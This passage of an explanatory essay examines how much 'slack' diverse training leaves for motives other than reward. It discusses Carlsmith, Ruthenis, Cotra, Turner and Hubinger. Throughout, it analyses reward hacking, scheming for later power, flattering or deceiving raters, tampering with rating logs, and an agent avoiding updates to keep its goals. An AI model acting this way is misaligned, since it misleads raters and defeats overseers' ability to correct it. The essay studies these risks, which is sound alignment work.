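# How much slack diverse training leaves for motives other than minimizing the loss

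## What training selects for, and what "slack" means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a training signal, which is a number that scores what the network does, and run an automatic procedure that changes the parameters to improve the score. The signal is called a loss if lower scores are better and a reward if higher scores are better.

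Many different models could score well on the same training signal, yet might behave quite differently once training ends. One might do each task as its users intend, while another might predict how its output will be scored and produce whatever scores best. AI safety researchers disagree about which kind training tends to produce, and about whether training on a wide variety of tasks settles the question. Much of the disagreement is about how far a model can fall short of the best attainable score and still be what training produces. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith called this margin "slack" in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

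### How training changes a network

Large language models start with next-token prediction. The network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Calculus then yields the gradient, which states for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

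θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss averaged over a batch of text, and η for the step size. The procedure then repeats many times with fresh text.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later and trains the model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) assigns a reward. The update makes the actions in better-rewarded attempts more probable and those in worse-rewarded attempts less probable. Each attempt pushes the parameters in the direction A ∇ log π, where π is the probability the model gave to the actions it took and A measures how the attempt's reward compares with a baseline.

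In GRPO, a common version of the method, the baseline is the average reward over several attempts at the same task. If a model tries a programming problem eight times and passes three times, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.375. Each pass then counts for +0.625 and each failure for −0.375, before some rescaling. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The update also can't directly strengthen an action the model never tried, however well it would have scored.

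### Behaviour and motive

Neither formula contains a term for the model's reasons. The update depends on the network's output, how that output scored, and which parameters contributed to the output. Two networks that always give the same outputs get the same score, even if their internal computations differ.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we can't conclude a model aims at reward just because reinforcement learning selected it for earning reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens whatever computations led the robot to pick up the rubbish, and those computations need not involve the button. Turner accepts that training selects for models that earn high reward, but points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal in a training environment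 is also the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects too. Turner also describes how a model could come to aim at reward. If thoughts about reward precede a rewarded action, the update can strengthen those thoughts as well.

In this debate, a model's motive is whatever aim best predicts which actions it chooses. The word doesn't imply feelings or a single fixed goal. Similarly, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, say a model has a motivation toward X if it favours actions that it believes will lead to X. They treat this description as only a summary of how inputs map to outputs. Even a small aim, such as closing every open bracket in a piece of code, qualifies.

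Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that motives matter even when models behave alike in training, because the models can behave differently afterwards. Suppose two models cheat on programming tests. If one cheats to get high scores in general, a more capable version might find quite new ways of getting them. If the other has only narrow habits suited to its training tasks, it is much less likely to pursue a strategy that nothing in training resembled.

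### A coding model and its tests

Programming is a useful example because developers train models this way and the scoring does go wrong in practice. They give the model a bug report from an open-source project, along with the code, and the model writes a patch. The patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes a set of tests, usually hidden from the model, and 0 otherwise.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of such tasks. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. One such test relied on a private method and a private flag that the bug report never mentioned. Tests also accepted wrong fixes. Even on tasks that passed the audit, about a quarter of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong, including one that ignored an option no test covered. SWE-bench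 Verified, a human-screened benchmark used for evaluation rather than training, has similar faults. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions, though it had picked problems that models often failed.

According to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), training reinforces incorrect behaviour when a wrong patch passes and penalises correct behaviour when a correct patch fails. These errors repeat, so they do not average out as random noise would. A test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time, which gives that program what *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) calls a standing reward.

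A model can collect that reward without aiming at it. Zhang trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, for 400 steps on short programming problems with weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong was at its long-run level within the first steps and stayed there. The models had also produced the same wrong outputs before training. The simplest reading is that the tests rewarded ordinary mistakes. Zhang acknowledges that larger models and longer training might give a different result.

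Models with different motives could respond to such tests differently. A *task-aiming* model tries to fix the bug as the report describes it, whatever the tests check. A *loss-aiming* model writes the patch that it expects to score best (the term covers rewards as well as losses). A model might also have a *proxy goal*, which usually favors the same actions as the training signal but sometimes favors different ones. For example, it might aim to make the error message disappear, which it could do by fixing the bug or by suppressing the message. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a set of forecasts about advanced AI, includes among the possible results of training both the goal of scoring highly and goals that match reward in training but diverge from it in new settings.

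Suppose that the model can read the tests, that there are 1,000 tasks, and that in 20 of them a test requires a wrong answer, such as an incorrect total. A skilled loss-aiming model notices the error and writes code that returns the wrong total, while an equally skilled task-aiming model returns the right one and fails. If both pass everything else, the first averages 1.00 and the second 0.98. A motive's *gap* is the difference between the best attainable average and the average a model with that motive achieves, here 0.02 for the task-aiming model. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly point out that when a coding agent's reward comes partly from test cases, a model motivated only to pass the correct tests scores below the maximum, because it could also have passed the erroneous ones.

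A faulty test does not always produce a gap. If the tests are hidden and one of them calls a private method whose name neither model can know, both models fail. To do better, the loss-aiming model must know that tests will score its patch and have some idea of what they contain. This is part of *situational awareness*, which Carlsmith, following the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, defines as a model's understanding of the process that trains it. Carlsmith compares a model that has this understanding and aims at the scoring to an engineer making widgets who aims for good performance reviews rather than good widgets.

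Such a model might look up the original fix and copy it. The Qwen Team found that their model retrieved solution material in 4.3% of its training attempts, and that those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Most of the other shortcuts they tracked, including tampering with tests, were associated with lower pass rates. At least one shortcut was therefore associated with higher reward, but these figures don't prove that it caused the difference or show why the model took it.

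A faulty test that a model could exploit affects training only once the model's attempts at the task earn different rewards from one another. Zhang and colleagues followed one training set through three GRPO runs, and only 2,365 of 3,840 groups of attempts contributed to the updates. Faulty tasks that the model had never solved before training almost never contributed, while faulty tasks that it had sometimes solved made up a fifth of the contributing groups.

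### Slack

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* asks whether an advanced model might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Several of its arguments depend on small differences in reward, so a section titled *On "slack" in training* considers how sensitive training is to such differences. Slack is, roughly, the room that training leaves for a model to earn less reward than its capabilities allow. The less slack there is, the more strongly the objection "but that model would be getting less reward than it could" counts against training producing that model. With more slack, one should be less sure what kind of model will result. Carlsmith compares low-slack training to a firm that dismisses anybody whose profits slip, and high-slack training to one whose staff can drink martinis at lunch as long as they bring in some money some of the time.

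The amount of slack affects how likely a model is to acquire a proxy goal. Suppose developers train a model to help people with science, and it acquires a general curiosity. Curiosity will often lead to helpful work, but occasionally it will lead the model to pursue an interesting question when a dull one would have helped more. Carlsmith thinks training with little slack may be fairly unlikely to produce a model driven by curiosity for its own sake. Such a model is more plausible when there is more slack.

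Carlsmith warns that he has no good way to make the idea of slack much more precise, and that it may turn out to mislead. Calculating the gap between two motives would require a list of training situations and the score each motive would earn in them. Slack is then something like the largest gap that training allows, and nobody can measure that directly from a training run. It presumably depends on how long the run lasts and what the model happens to try, and there may be no sharp limit. Carlsmith suggests that slack varies by stage, with less in pretraining (the long phase of next-token prediction) than in the reinforcement learning that follows. He also thinks developers could plausibly control it, for example by training for longer and on more data. He states all this in terms of reward, but he uses the word loosely for any feedback signal, including prediction error.

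### Untested differences and tolerated shortfalls

A model can end up with an unintended goal even when training leaves no slack. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, in environments where coins are the only gold things. A model that wants gold objects of any kind will collect the same coins and earn the same reward. Its gap is zero, so Carlsmith calls its goal a "max reward" goal, and no amount of pressure toward higher reward will select against it. More slack would also allow models that earn less reward, such as one that sometimes goes after red things or one that wastes time thinking before going for the coins.

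The developers have to change the environments to separate the model that wants coins from the model that wants gold. They could put a gold cupcake where it is easier to reach than a gold coin and reward only the coin. The model that wants gold would then go for the cupcake and lose reward.

An unintended motive can therefore survive training if it does as well as aiming at the signal in every training situation, or if it does worse in some but by too little for training to remove it. Slack refers only to the second case. In the programming example, if every test were sound and complete, the task-aiming and loss-aiming models would write equally successful patches, and training would not test the difference between them. With the 20 tasks with wrong answers added, the task-aiming model falls 0.02 behind, and it survives only if that shortfall is too small for training to correct.

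Diverse tasks test differences between motives that earlier training left untested, and more intense training reduces shortfalls in reward that would otherwise be tolerated. Training on a million more rooms in which only the coins are gold won't change the model that wants gold. If one room with a cupcake is added to a million without, that model's average reward falls short by at most a millionth of the reward available in a room, and training may well not correct such a small shortfall. A varied set of tasks can therefore expose many differences between motives even if none of them lowers the reward much. In practice the two influences are hard to separate, because developers who train a model for longer often add new kinds of tasks as well.

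There are roughly three views on what diverse training does to motives. Ruthenis (2022), in *In defense of wrapper minds*, argues that optimizing an agent for performance across sufficiently diverse environments must produce one that pursues the training signal's goal, because any other goal would at some point distract the agent from it and training would gradually remove that other goal. Others reply that models with other motives can score as well or nearly as well, and that training does not remove small shortfalls. Mallen and Shlegeris hold that several quite different motives, including aiming at reward, tie for the best score, so something other than the score must determine which one the model ends up with.

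## The case that broad training leaves room only for a model that aims at the signal

By 2022, several critics had attacked the idea that advanced AI systems would be "wrapper minds", general problem-solvers attached to one fixed goal. They saw no reason why an intelligent system had to take that form. Ruthenis's *In defense of wrapper minds* agrees that intelligence alone doesn't require it, but argues that every known process for producing intelligent systems repeatedly corrects an agent against some outside standard. Ruthenis thinks that enough correction, in enough different settings, pushes the agent toward pursuing that standard and nothing else.

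### From repeated correction to a single aim

Training changes a model a lot when its behavior scores badly, and later updates tend to shrink as the model improves. Ruthenis infers from this that training in effect searches for a model that already does whatever the next update would have pushed it to do.

In a narrow setting, a model can reach that point without aiming at the signal. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic correctly without pursuing any goal. Habits fitted to one environment often work as well as deliberate planning and take much less time. Ruthenis also accepts that in more complex environments, a collection of drives, each active in its own circumstances, can be a good substitute for the goal that training rewards.

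The next premise is that no such substitute works everywhere. Whatever the habits and drives jointly favour, the signal will reward something else in at least one environment. If training keeps moving the model among very different environments, including some unlike any it has met, it will eventually reach those where the substitute fails. The model will score worse there, and the updates will weaken whatever caused the lower score.

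In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, which accompany a 2022 report on the risk of AI takeover, Ajeya Cotra describes an experiment that lacked that variety. Researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze, and the gem was always yellow. When the agent later encountered both gems and other yellow objects, it went for the yellow objects. Training with gems of many colours would probably have produced an agent that pursues gems, because the rewarded objects would no longer have shared a colour.

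Ruthenis applies the same reasoning to goals that a model holds alongside the rewarded one. Some environments will give the agent barely enough resources to succeed, so if it spends any of them on something else, it will fail, and training will correct it. In the comments, Ruthenis gives the example of a boat in a racing game that is rewarded for winning but comes to like circling in a lagoon before it heads for the finish. The circles vary in length by chance. Shorter ones lead to faster wins, so training favours them, and the circles shrink until the boat stops making them. Training corrects any goal that distracts the agent, and the correction is stronger the more distracting the goal is.

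If all this is right, only an agent that pursues the rewarded goal itself, as hard as it can, needs no further correction. Such an agent doesn't have to think about its goal at every step. One commenter doubted that explicit planning could compete with learned habits in rich environments, because planning takes so much computation. Ruthenis replied that an agent can plan at a high level and leave the details to habit, as a person making coffee doesn't plan each hand movement.

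### Which goal variety would favour

The goal Ruthenis has in mind is the natural one that the rewards are "shaped around", such as winning the race or finding the cheese in a maze. Ruthenis rejects the reading that models will come to crave reward itself. An agent that had fully learned to find cheese would look for it even in a bizarre maze with an unfamiliar kind of cheese, but it would have no interest in seizing the computer that records its score.

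AI 2027 draws a similar distinction between a model that wants the reinforcement itself and one that tries to do whatever would score highly if training were still going on. The two act alike in ordinary training, but they behave differently when training has ended or when they can edit the code that scores them.

If the tests for the coding model described earlier were all accurate, the natural goal behind them would be to fix the bug as the report describes it. Ruthenis's argument would then predict a model that aims at the task, and more varied training would make that outcome more likely. But 20 of the 1,000 tasks have tests that accept only a wrong answer. With those tasks included, the goal that fits every reward is "write what the tests will accept" rather than "fix the bug".

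Ruthenis touches on this problem in the comments. If developers rewarded or punished winning a race depending on random features of the course, the shortest description of what they were rewarding would be the reward function itself. Ruthenis expects most realistic training to be more coherent than that, and to point at one natural goal or a set of them. So the argument from variety favours a loss-aiming model over a task-aiming one only if the signal departs from the intended task in ways that a model can anticipate.

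### The pressure on a model that means well

Cotra supplies that missing premise in a 2022 report. In its hypothetical scenario, a company trains a single powerful model, called Alex, on a wide range of tasks, using human ratings and automated rewards. Alex has a good deal of situational awareness.

A reader of the report objected that a model would learn to help people long before it had this awareness, and would already be earning high rewards by doing so. The reader asked what would then push the model to care about reward instead, and thought that helping people and earning reward would conflict only through rare accidents, such as an operator's mistake or a cosmic ray that corrupts a number in memory.

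Cotra disagreed that the conflicts would be rare. Because people have biases and limited time, a model can nearly always do slightly better by telling them what they want to hear or by playing down a small flaw in its work. Cotra thought this was true of almost every complex task, and that a model with a benevolent goal would therefore be under constant pressure to put the score first. The reader found this reply fairly convincing.

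How much a model's average score falls when it resists a temptation depends partly on how often the temptation arises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on every task a candid account of finished work scores 0.90 and a slightly flattering one scores 0.91. A candid model then averages 0.01 less than a flattering one, the same shortfall as losing a full point on one task in a hundred. Now suppose that tampering with the rating software would add 0.1 to the score, but is possible on only one task in 100,000. Always declining to tamper lowers a model's average score by one millionth of a point.

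The appendices discuss how Alex might tamper by editing the log of its actions before raters see it, or by changing the software so that a thumbs-down registers as a thumbs-up. Cotra calls this more speculative than the softer kinds of manipulation. Opportunities to tamper may be rare, and people who discovered it would probably punish it heavily. The case for constant pressure therefore depends mostly on ordinary flattery and concealment.

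Cotra also ranks motives by how reliably they lead to reward. When two motives recommend different actions, training strengthens the one that is the better guide. A wish to help people is a good guide and may well survive in some form. But an aim at the final reward is a better one, and so the wish to help should give way wherever the two conflict. (Cotra gives the same top rank to long-term goals that a model could serve by scoring well.)

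Improving the ratings would not change this ranking, in Cotra's view. If Alex talks with people who believe the Earth is flat, while better-informed people rate its honesty, it does best by telling the truth about the Earth. But the company has only so many well-informed raters, and Alex can behave as though the best of them were always watching and deceive people only where even those raters would miss it. Developers might also lower a reward later, after discovering that an action did harm. Cotra argues that this would teach the model to care about the reward after any corrections, however late they come.

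These measures leave the loss-aiming model with the highest score but reduce its lead. Better raters catch more of the flattery, so a candid model is at less of a disadvantage. If training tolerates small shortfalls, narrowing the gap could let a candid model survive, and Cotra's argument about which motive ranks highest doesn't address that possibility.

### What situational awareness adds

Cotra expects models to become situationally aware fairly early, probably long before they can transform the economy. Before then, a model is probably best described as a collection of rules of thumb. Around the time it can reason about pursuing reward directly, training begins to favour that reasoning because it leads to more reward. Cotra thinks a single, simple objective would form later, if at all.

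Reasoning about how to maximize reward becomes more useful as training tasks become more varied. On a narrow set of tasks, a model can do well by repeating what worked before, and developers could perhaps design the tasks so that being helpful and honest always scored best. On a very wide set, a model will often have no learned habit that fits, but it can still work out what to do if it considers how to maximize reward in the case at hand. According to Cold Takes, the advantage of this approach over a rule such as "do something basically reasonable" grows as the model more often meets situations unlike any it has seen.

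Some researchers hope that having many kinds of people rate the model will instead favor honesty, because the raters' errors might cancel out and honesty might be the only policy that pleases them all. Cotra agrees that a model may slant its answer less if it can't predict whether a conservative or a liberal will rate it. But the model can use clues about the rater, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Variety also wouldn't keep the model from recognizing that it is in training.

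Cotra's comparison between reasoning and habit does not quite show that broad training leaves room only for a model that aims at the signal. Unfamiliar tasks favour a model that can reason over one that relies on memory, but a model that aims at the task can also reason, by working out what its user wants. If the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, this model scores as well as one that aims at the signal, however unfamiliar the task. Reasoning about the grader gives a model an advantage only when the grading contains errors.

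The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made a related claim about short-term goals, which concern only what happens within the present task. He argues that very few short-term goals lead a model to minimize its loss competently, and the only one he names is minimizing the loss itself. He thinks a wide range of long-term goals would do so. A model with a short-term goal has no later plans that a good score would protect, so it will score well only if its goal is the score or happens to require the same actions. For instance, the coding model whose only goal is to make the error message disappear will fail any test that detects it suppressing the message.

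The number of such goals depends on how competent the behaviour has to be. Fixing the bug as described is also a short-term goal, and a model with that goal passes 980 of the 1,000 tasks in the earlier example. Christiano's claim excludes this goal if only a perfect average counts as competent, but if 0.98 is close enough, many short-term goals may qualify.

AI 2027 restated the argument in 2025 for a fictional model, Agent-3, that can do a research engineer's work. If Agent-3 aims at anything other than reinforcement, it will sometimes score lower in training than a model obsessed with reinforcement would, and training will then change it. The forecast applies this even to a model that faithfully follows its developers' written rules, because training pushes the model away from following those rules whenever they conflict with what the graders reward.

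### The charge of circularity

A commenter who debated Ruthenis thought the argument about variety was empty. The commenter found it easy to imagine a training run that rewards one goal throughout and still produces a highly capable agent with a different goal. Ruthenis could always answer that the environments weren't diverse enough, the run was too short, or the optimizer was too weak. If every counterexample gets such an answer, the commenter said, the argument reduces to the claim that selecting hard enough for an agent with a certain goal will produce an agent with that goal, which wouldn't help anyone predict the result of a real run.

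Ruthenis largely accepted the description ("Well, yes") but denied that the idea was useless. Each new training scenario narrows the set of goals that fit what the developers are rewarding. In the gold-coin example, the room with a cupcake counts against wanting gold things, and a room with a round button would count against wanting round things. Ruthenis argued that if training were fully varied and the model scored perfectly, only the rewarded goal would remain. Real training falls short of that, but the closer it comes, the closer the model should be to pursuing the rewarded goal.

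This answers the charge for one version of the claim, which predicts that an agent trained on gems of many colours will chase yellow objects less often than one trained only on yellow gems. That prediction could turn out false, and its definition of variety doesn't mention the outcome. The claim about the limit is harder to defend. We can always describe another goal that fits every training room so far, such as wanting coins except in rooms with blue doors, and training excludes that goal only by including a room with a blue door.

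The critic replied that real training runs may never reach that limit. Even if only the rewarded goal would survive a trillion episodes, a capable model might form a different goal in the first million, understand its situation, and find a way to stop training from changing that goal. Constant variation might also keep the model from forming any stable motive. The critic also doubted that developers could supply enough variety, since the possible situations are practically unlimited and developers would have to foresee which ones a clever model would bring about.

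The critic also questioned whether information about the goal has to change what the model wants. Each new scenario could teach a model more about exactly what its developers reward, even the code of the reward function, without making it care about the reward. A partial answer is that a model that knows what scores well but does something else gets a lower score wherever the two differ, and training updates act on that shortfall. This answer fails for a model that has a separate reason to score well, because it loses no score.

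Ruthenis then defined a diverse environment differently, as one too varied for a model with limited memory to store a habit for every part of it. One could in principle check this without knowing the model's goals, so the definition isn't circular, but it makes the conclusion depend on what a model does in situations for which it has no stored habit.

### How much each premise has to bear

Ruthenis's post contains both a strong conclusion and a weak one. The strong conclusion is that sufficiently varied training necessarily finds a model that pursues the rewarded goal and removes every other goal. The weak one is that training moves models in that direction, by a complicated route that might end halfway. They need different things from the premises, and it helps to write out the gap for a given motive *m*:

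gap(*m*) = Σ *p*(*e*) × [*best*(*e*) − *score*(*m*, *e*)]

Here *p*(*e*) is the share of training spent in environment *e*, *best*(*e*) is the best attainable score in *e*, and *score*(*m*, *e*) is the score a model with motive *m* gets in *e*. The sum is over all training environments.

The strong conclusion requires every motive except aiming at the signal to have a gap above zero, and training to continue until no gap remains. A single rival motive that matches the best score in every environment would defeat it. AI 2027 raises this possibility against its own argument. Grading might be accurate enough that following the written rules never conflicts with scoring well, or a perfect proxy might exist, such as moving up and to the right in some video games. The weak conclusion can tolerate such exceptions because it requires only that most proxy goals lose some score reasonably often, which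 Cotra's claim about flattery and concealment would establish.

The premise that training corrects a goal in proportion to how much it raises the loss supports the weak conclusion much better than the strong one. If a goal barely raises the loss, then by Ruthenis's account the updates barely push against it. Removing it completely would take either unlimited training or updates precise enough to act on arbitrarily small differences. AI 2027 makes the same point about conflicts that occur very rarely. A training run has a finite number of steps, so a trend that would eventually remove the goal may not matter in practice.

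Another premise, that updates correct whatever scores badly, holds only for things the model tries. Ruthenis's critic imagined developers who take a strong chess program and begin rewarding it for sending its king unprotected toward the enemy pawns. The program has learned never to do this, so it never receives the reward and its play doesn't change. Ruthenis granted the point and attributed the oversight to a habit of thinking about training on fixed data, where the right answer is always present, as in next-token prediction. Ruthenis still expected any training that leads to general intelligence to make models explore widely. The objection is weaker against Cotra's argument, because a model will describe its work a little more favourably on some attempts than on others without any special effort to explore. It applies more to elaborate schemes to manipulate the grader, which a model may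 never stumble on.

The argument also requires the loss-aiming model to score best. For the strong conclusion, this model must predict its grader correctly in every environment, and thinking about the grader must never lower its score. A real model will sometimes guess wrong and might, for example, exaggerate to a rater who checks. The weak conclusion requires only that thinking about the grader raises the model's score on average.

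Both conclusions also assume that a correction changes what the model aims at. The reader who debated Cotra noted that a model might instead learn to flatter raters as one more habit and keep its other motives. If both outcomes led to the same behaviour in training, perfect optimization would not favour either one. Cotra expects the first highly capable systems to have messy motives rather than a single objective, but expects honesty to play a smaller part in them than the pursuit of reward.

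Cotra puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a powerful model not to pursue its score, arguing that they must think gradient descent falls short of the optimum in some consistent and known way. Cotra would be reassured if researchers could repeatedly predict such failures. For example, they might show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. The yellow-gem experiment wouldn't count, because chasing yellow never lowered that agent's reward in training. This is a very demanding standard, since someone could have good reason to think that training leaves some shortfalls uncorrected without being able to say in advance which ones.

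Humans offer some evidence against the strong conclusion. People learn from rewards in the brain across widely varied circumstances, yet AI 2027 observes that most are not obsessed with their own reinforcement. The closest examples are people addicted to drugs and egoists who deliberately put their own happiness first. Ruthenis treats humans as a case in which the movement toward the signal stopped partway, which fits the weak conclusion but leaves open how far a model would get. Three AI 2027 authors put the chance that reinforcement would feature prominently among Agent-3's goals at 50%, 20% and 5%.

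## The case that nearly optimal motives survive

Ruthenis's strong conclusion requires training to continue until no gap remains. Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*, thinks real training comes nowhere near this. If he is right, a model can keep a motive that lowers its score somewhat, and the existence of a better-scoring alternative is much weaker evidence about which model training will produce.

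### The dispute under Carlsmith's report

Turner made this case most directly in 2023, in the comments on Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*. The discussion began when another researcher, Quintin Pope, objected to the idea that a model might score well only as a means to some later goal. Pope compared such a model to an image generator that first creates a picture of a llama internally, deletes it, and then draws what the user asked for. The number of possible llamas doesn't make such generators likely, because the network would have to devote parameters to the llama without improving the final image.

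Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that working out how to do well in training is hard, so every model needs a way to work it out. A model whose only goal is a good score needs a built-in specification of what counts as one. A model with a long-term goal could instead work out, from its knowledge of the world, that it needs to score well and how to do so. A third kind might work out what people want and do that. Hubinger thought the most likely model was whichever was easiest to produce through training.

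Turner objected to the premise that a model has to do so well. Turner said people describe an algorithm in words, such as a set of interwoven rules of thumb for predicting text. Then they describe another that would get a lower loss, such as one that reasons through the whole situation before every token to work out which prediction will score best. They conclude that training will tend to find the reasoner. Turner said this doesn't follow, because loss doesn't constrain the result of training that tightly, and asked where the assumption had come from.

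Much of the argument in Cotra's report has this form. In it, training replaces a model's wish to help people with the aim of getting reward, because a model with that aim scores higher.

### Early stopping, distillation and theory

Turner's first piece of evidence was early stopping. Developers often end a training run while the loss is still falling, because training a larger model for less time makes better use of the same computing budget. Suppose a run stops at a loss of 2.05 and would have levelled off at 2.00. The finished model isn't the best one its parameters could express, so an argument that assumes otherwise has a false premise.

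But we can't tell what causes the shortfall from its size. The model might be 0.05 short because it hasn't yet learned many rare facts. Training could still have removed a bad habit that added only 0.001 to the loss, if the habit affected every batch and was easy to correct. Early stopping therefore shows that some shortfalls survive, but not that one caused by a model's motive would.

Knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", is better evidence. An ordinary label for a photograph might be just "cat", while the teacher might give a probability of 0.90 to a cat, 0.09 to a lynx and 0.01 to a dog, which gives the student more to learn from. Turner pointed out that the student reaches a substantially lower loss than a network with the same architecture that starts from random parameters and trains on ordinary labels until it stops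 improving. Since both networks have the same parameters to adjust, there must be parameter settings with a lower loss that ordinary training did not find and would not have found with more time.

How much this proves depends on whether we compare loss on the training examples or on new ones. If the student does better only on new examples, ordinary training might have minimized the training loss but generalized worse. This matters less in language model pretraining, where most of the text in each batch is new to the model. Even there, we can't tell from distillation which of the better models are hard to find, and a model that aims to minimize the loss might be hard or easy to find.

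Turner also argued that no theory is precise enough to justify the usual reasoning. PAC-Bayes bounds are mathematical guarantees about how often a trained network will make mistakes on new data. By Turner's account, the best results at the time guaranteed an error rate of at most 2.7% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, when the actual rate was 2%, and Turner considered this a big achievement. But we can't use a theory that leaves 0.7 percentage points of uncertainty about digit recognition to predict whether training will correct a difference of one millionth in a large language model's average score.

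These bounds also concern how well performance carries over to new data, not how close training gets to the lowest loss. The lack of a good theory leaves Turner's opponents without a proof, but it doesn't show that small shortfalls survive, and Turner hasn't proved that they do.

The evidence counts against the claim that training produces whichever model would score best. It is compatible with the weaker claim that, all else equal, training is more likely to produce a better-scoring model than a worse-scoring one. Hubinger's defence used something closer to the weaker claim.

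### Treating the score as a requirement

Hubinger denied having assumed that a model must try to do well in training. A model that simply does what people intend can score well without thinking about its score. What training selects on, in Hubinger's view, is some combination of the score and everything else that makes one model easier to produce than another, such as its simplicity. Researchers call these other influences inductive biases, or the *prior*. Nobody knows how training trades them off against the score, so Hubinger suggested holding one fixed and studying the other. In symbols, we can consider two problems:

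minimize L(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ c

minimize C(θ) subject to L(θ) ≤ ℓ

Here L is the loss, C measures how strongly the prior counts against a model, and c and ℓ are limits we choose. Hubinger finds it easiest to set ℓ at the performance we expect of powerful future models and ask which algorithm meets that requirement with the least difficulty.

In the programming example, the loss-aiming model averages 1.00 and the task-aiming model 0.98. Suppose a third model, which aims only to make error messages disappear, averages 0.90. If the requirement is 0.99, only the loss-aiming model qualifies. At 0.95 the task-aiming model qualifies too, and the choice between them depends on the prior. At 0.85 all three qualify. Carlsmith's slack is the gap between the requirement and the best attainable score. Hubinger's method can accommodate any amount of slack, but it doesn't determine how much there is.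 Hubinger acknowledged that it is unclear how well a model must score, relative to the prior.

Turner at first found this somewhat more reasonable, but said that hardly anyone who argues from low loss reasons this way. He said these people claim that if deceptive models get a lower loss, they are a serious problem, but when challenged defend the weaker claim that thinking about loss and biases together provides some evidence. Hubinger answered that different people believe different things and shouldn't have to defend one another's claims.

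On reflection, Turner withdrew the partial concession. We don't know that training selects on a combination of loss and prior in the sense Hubinger's argument requires, and adding the prior to an unsupported claim about loss doesn't support it. Turner asked what predictions follow from the phrase "training selects for low loss algorithms" once someone spells out "selects for". Turner described training as a series of small local changes, and neither of Hubinger's two problems describes a procedure like that.

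Turner is right that the constrained problems are a simplification and nobody has derived them from the update rule. But we can often predict something from the score alone. A network that trains on chess games will usually get better at chess, however its parameters change along the way. Turner accepts that loss tends to fall during training. The disagreement is over whether we can use such a broad tendency to make predictions about two models that score almost the same.

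Even if it can, the prediction won't always favour a model that thinks about its training. Carlsmith notes that a model which scores well for the sake of a later goal has to do extra reasoning, for example about whether now is a good time to stop cooperating. That reasoning takes time or parameters that could have gone into the task. This disadvantage may be small for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* says such models have room to think about takeover plans, and argues that Carlsmith's report only partly explains why these plans are absent from the reasoning of models like DeepSeek-R1.

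### Rewards that a model never finds

Like the chess program that never exposes its king, a model can miss a reward because it never tries the actions that would earn it. In Turner's example, a glitch in the strategy game *StarCraft II* would give AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing it, a million points of reward for performing a particular sequence of 300 actions. If AlphaStar had a one-in-ten chance of picking the right action each time, it would complete the sequence by accident once in 10^300 attempts, so the glitch would have no effect on the updates.

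The glitch leaves a huge gap between every ordinary way of playing and the best attainable score, which now includes the million points. But that gap exerts no pressure in training. To predict the result of a real run, we should compare a motive with the alternatives that turn up among the model's attempts, not with the best behaviour anyone can describe.

Turner suggested, without having checked the mathematics, that even endless training might not uncover the glitch. A program that keeps winning with familiar strategies will try unfamiliar ones less and less. Suppose its chance of finding the glitch is one in a million in the first game and shrinks by 0.1% with each game after that. Added up over infinitely many games, the chances come to

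10⁻⁶ / (1 − 0.999) = 10⁻³

so the program has at most one chance in a thousand of ever finding it.

Theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement learning methods will reach the best possible policy. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table estimating how much reward can follow from each state, and repeatedly passes those estimates back to neighbouring states until a large reward far away affects what the agent does. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that these theorems don't apply to AI systems in the real world. If they applied to people, anyone's learning algorithm could make them travel across the world for cocaine. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so no sensible agent explores that thoroughly.

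Elsewhere, Turner added that trained agents fall short of the maximum reward all the time. DQN, an early system that learned to play Atari games, often died in them, and AlphaZero probably doesn't play perfect chess. These cases are weaker evidence about motives, because DQN may have died from lack of skill, whereas Carlsmith's slack concerns models that get less reward than their abilities allow.

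A capable model might also avoid a reward on purpose. Turner imagines an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and then encounters a maze with a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and so get fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze and training never changes it. One commenter objected that an agent able to predict such a large update could also predict the large reward, and that existing systems that plan with a model of their environment would go and get it. Another replied that such systems also rely on learned estimates of what is valuable, which can differ from the reward. The example works only if the agent already cares about raspberries enough to protect that aim, so it describes how an established motive could last but gives no reason to expect an early, half-formed one to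 do so.

### Improvements with no route to them

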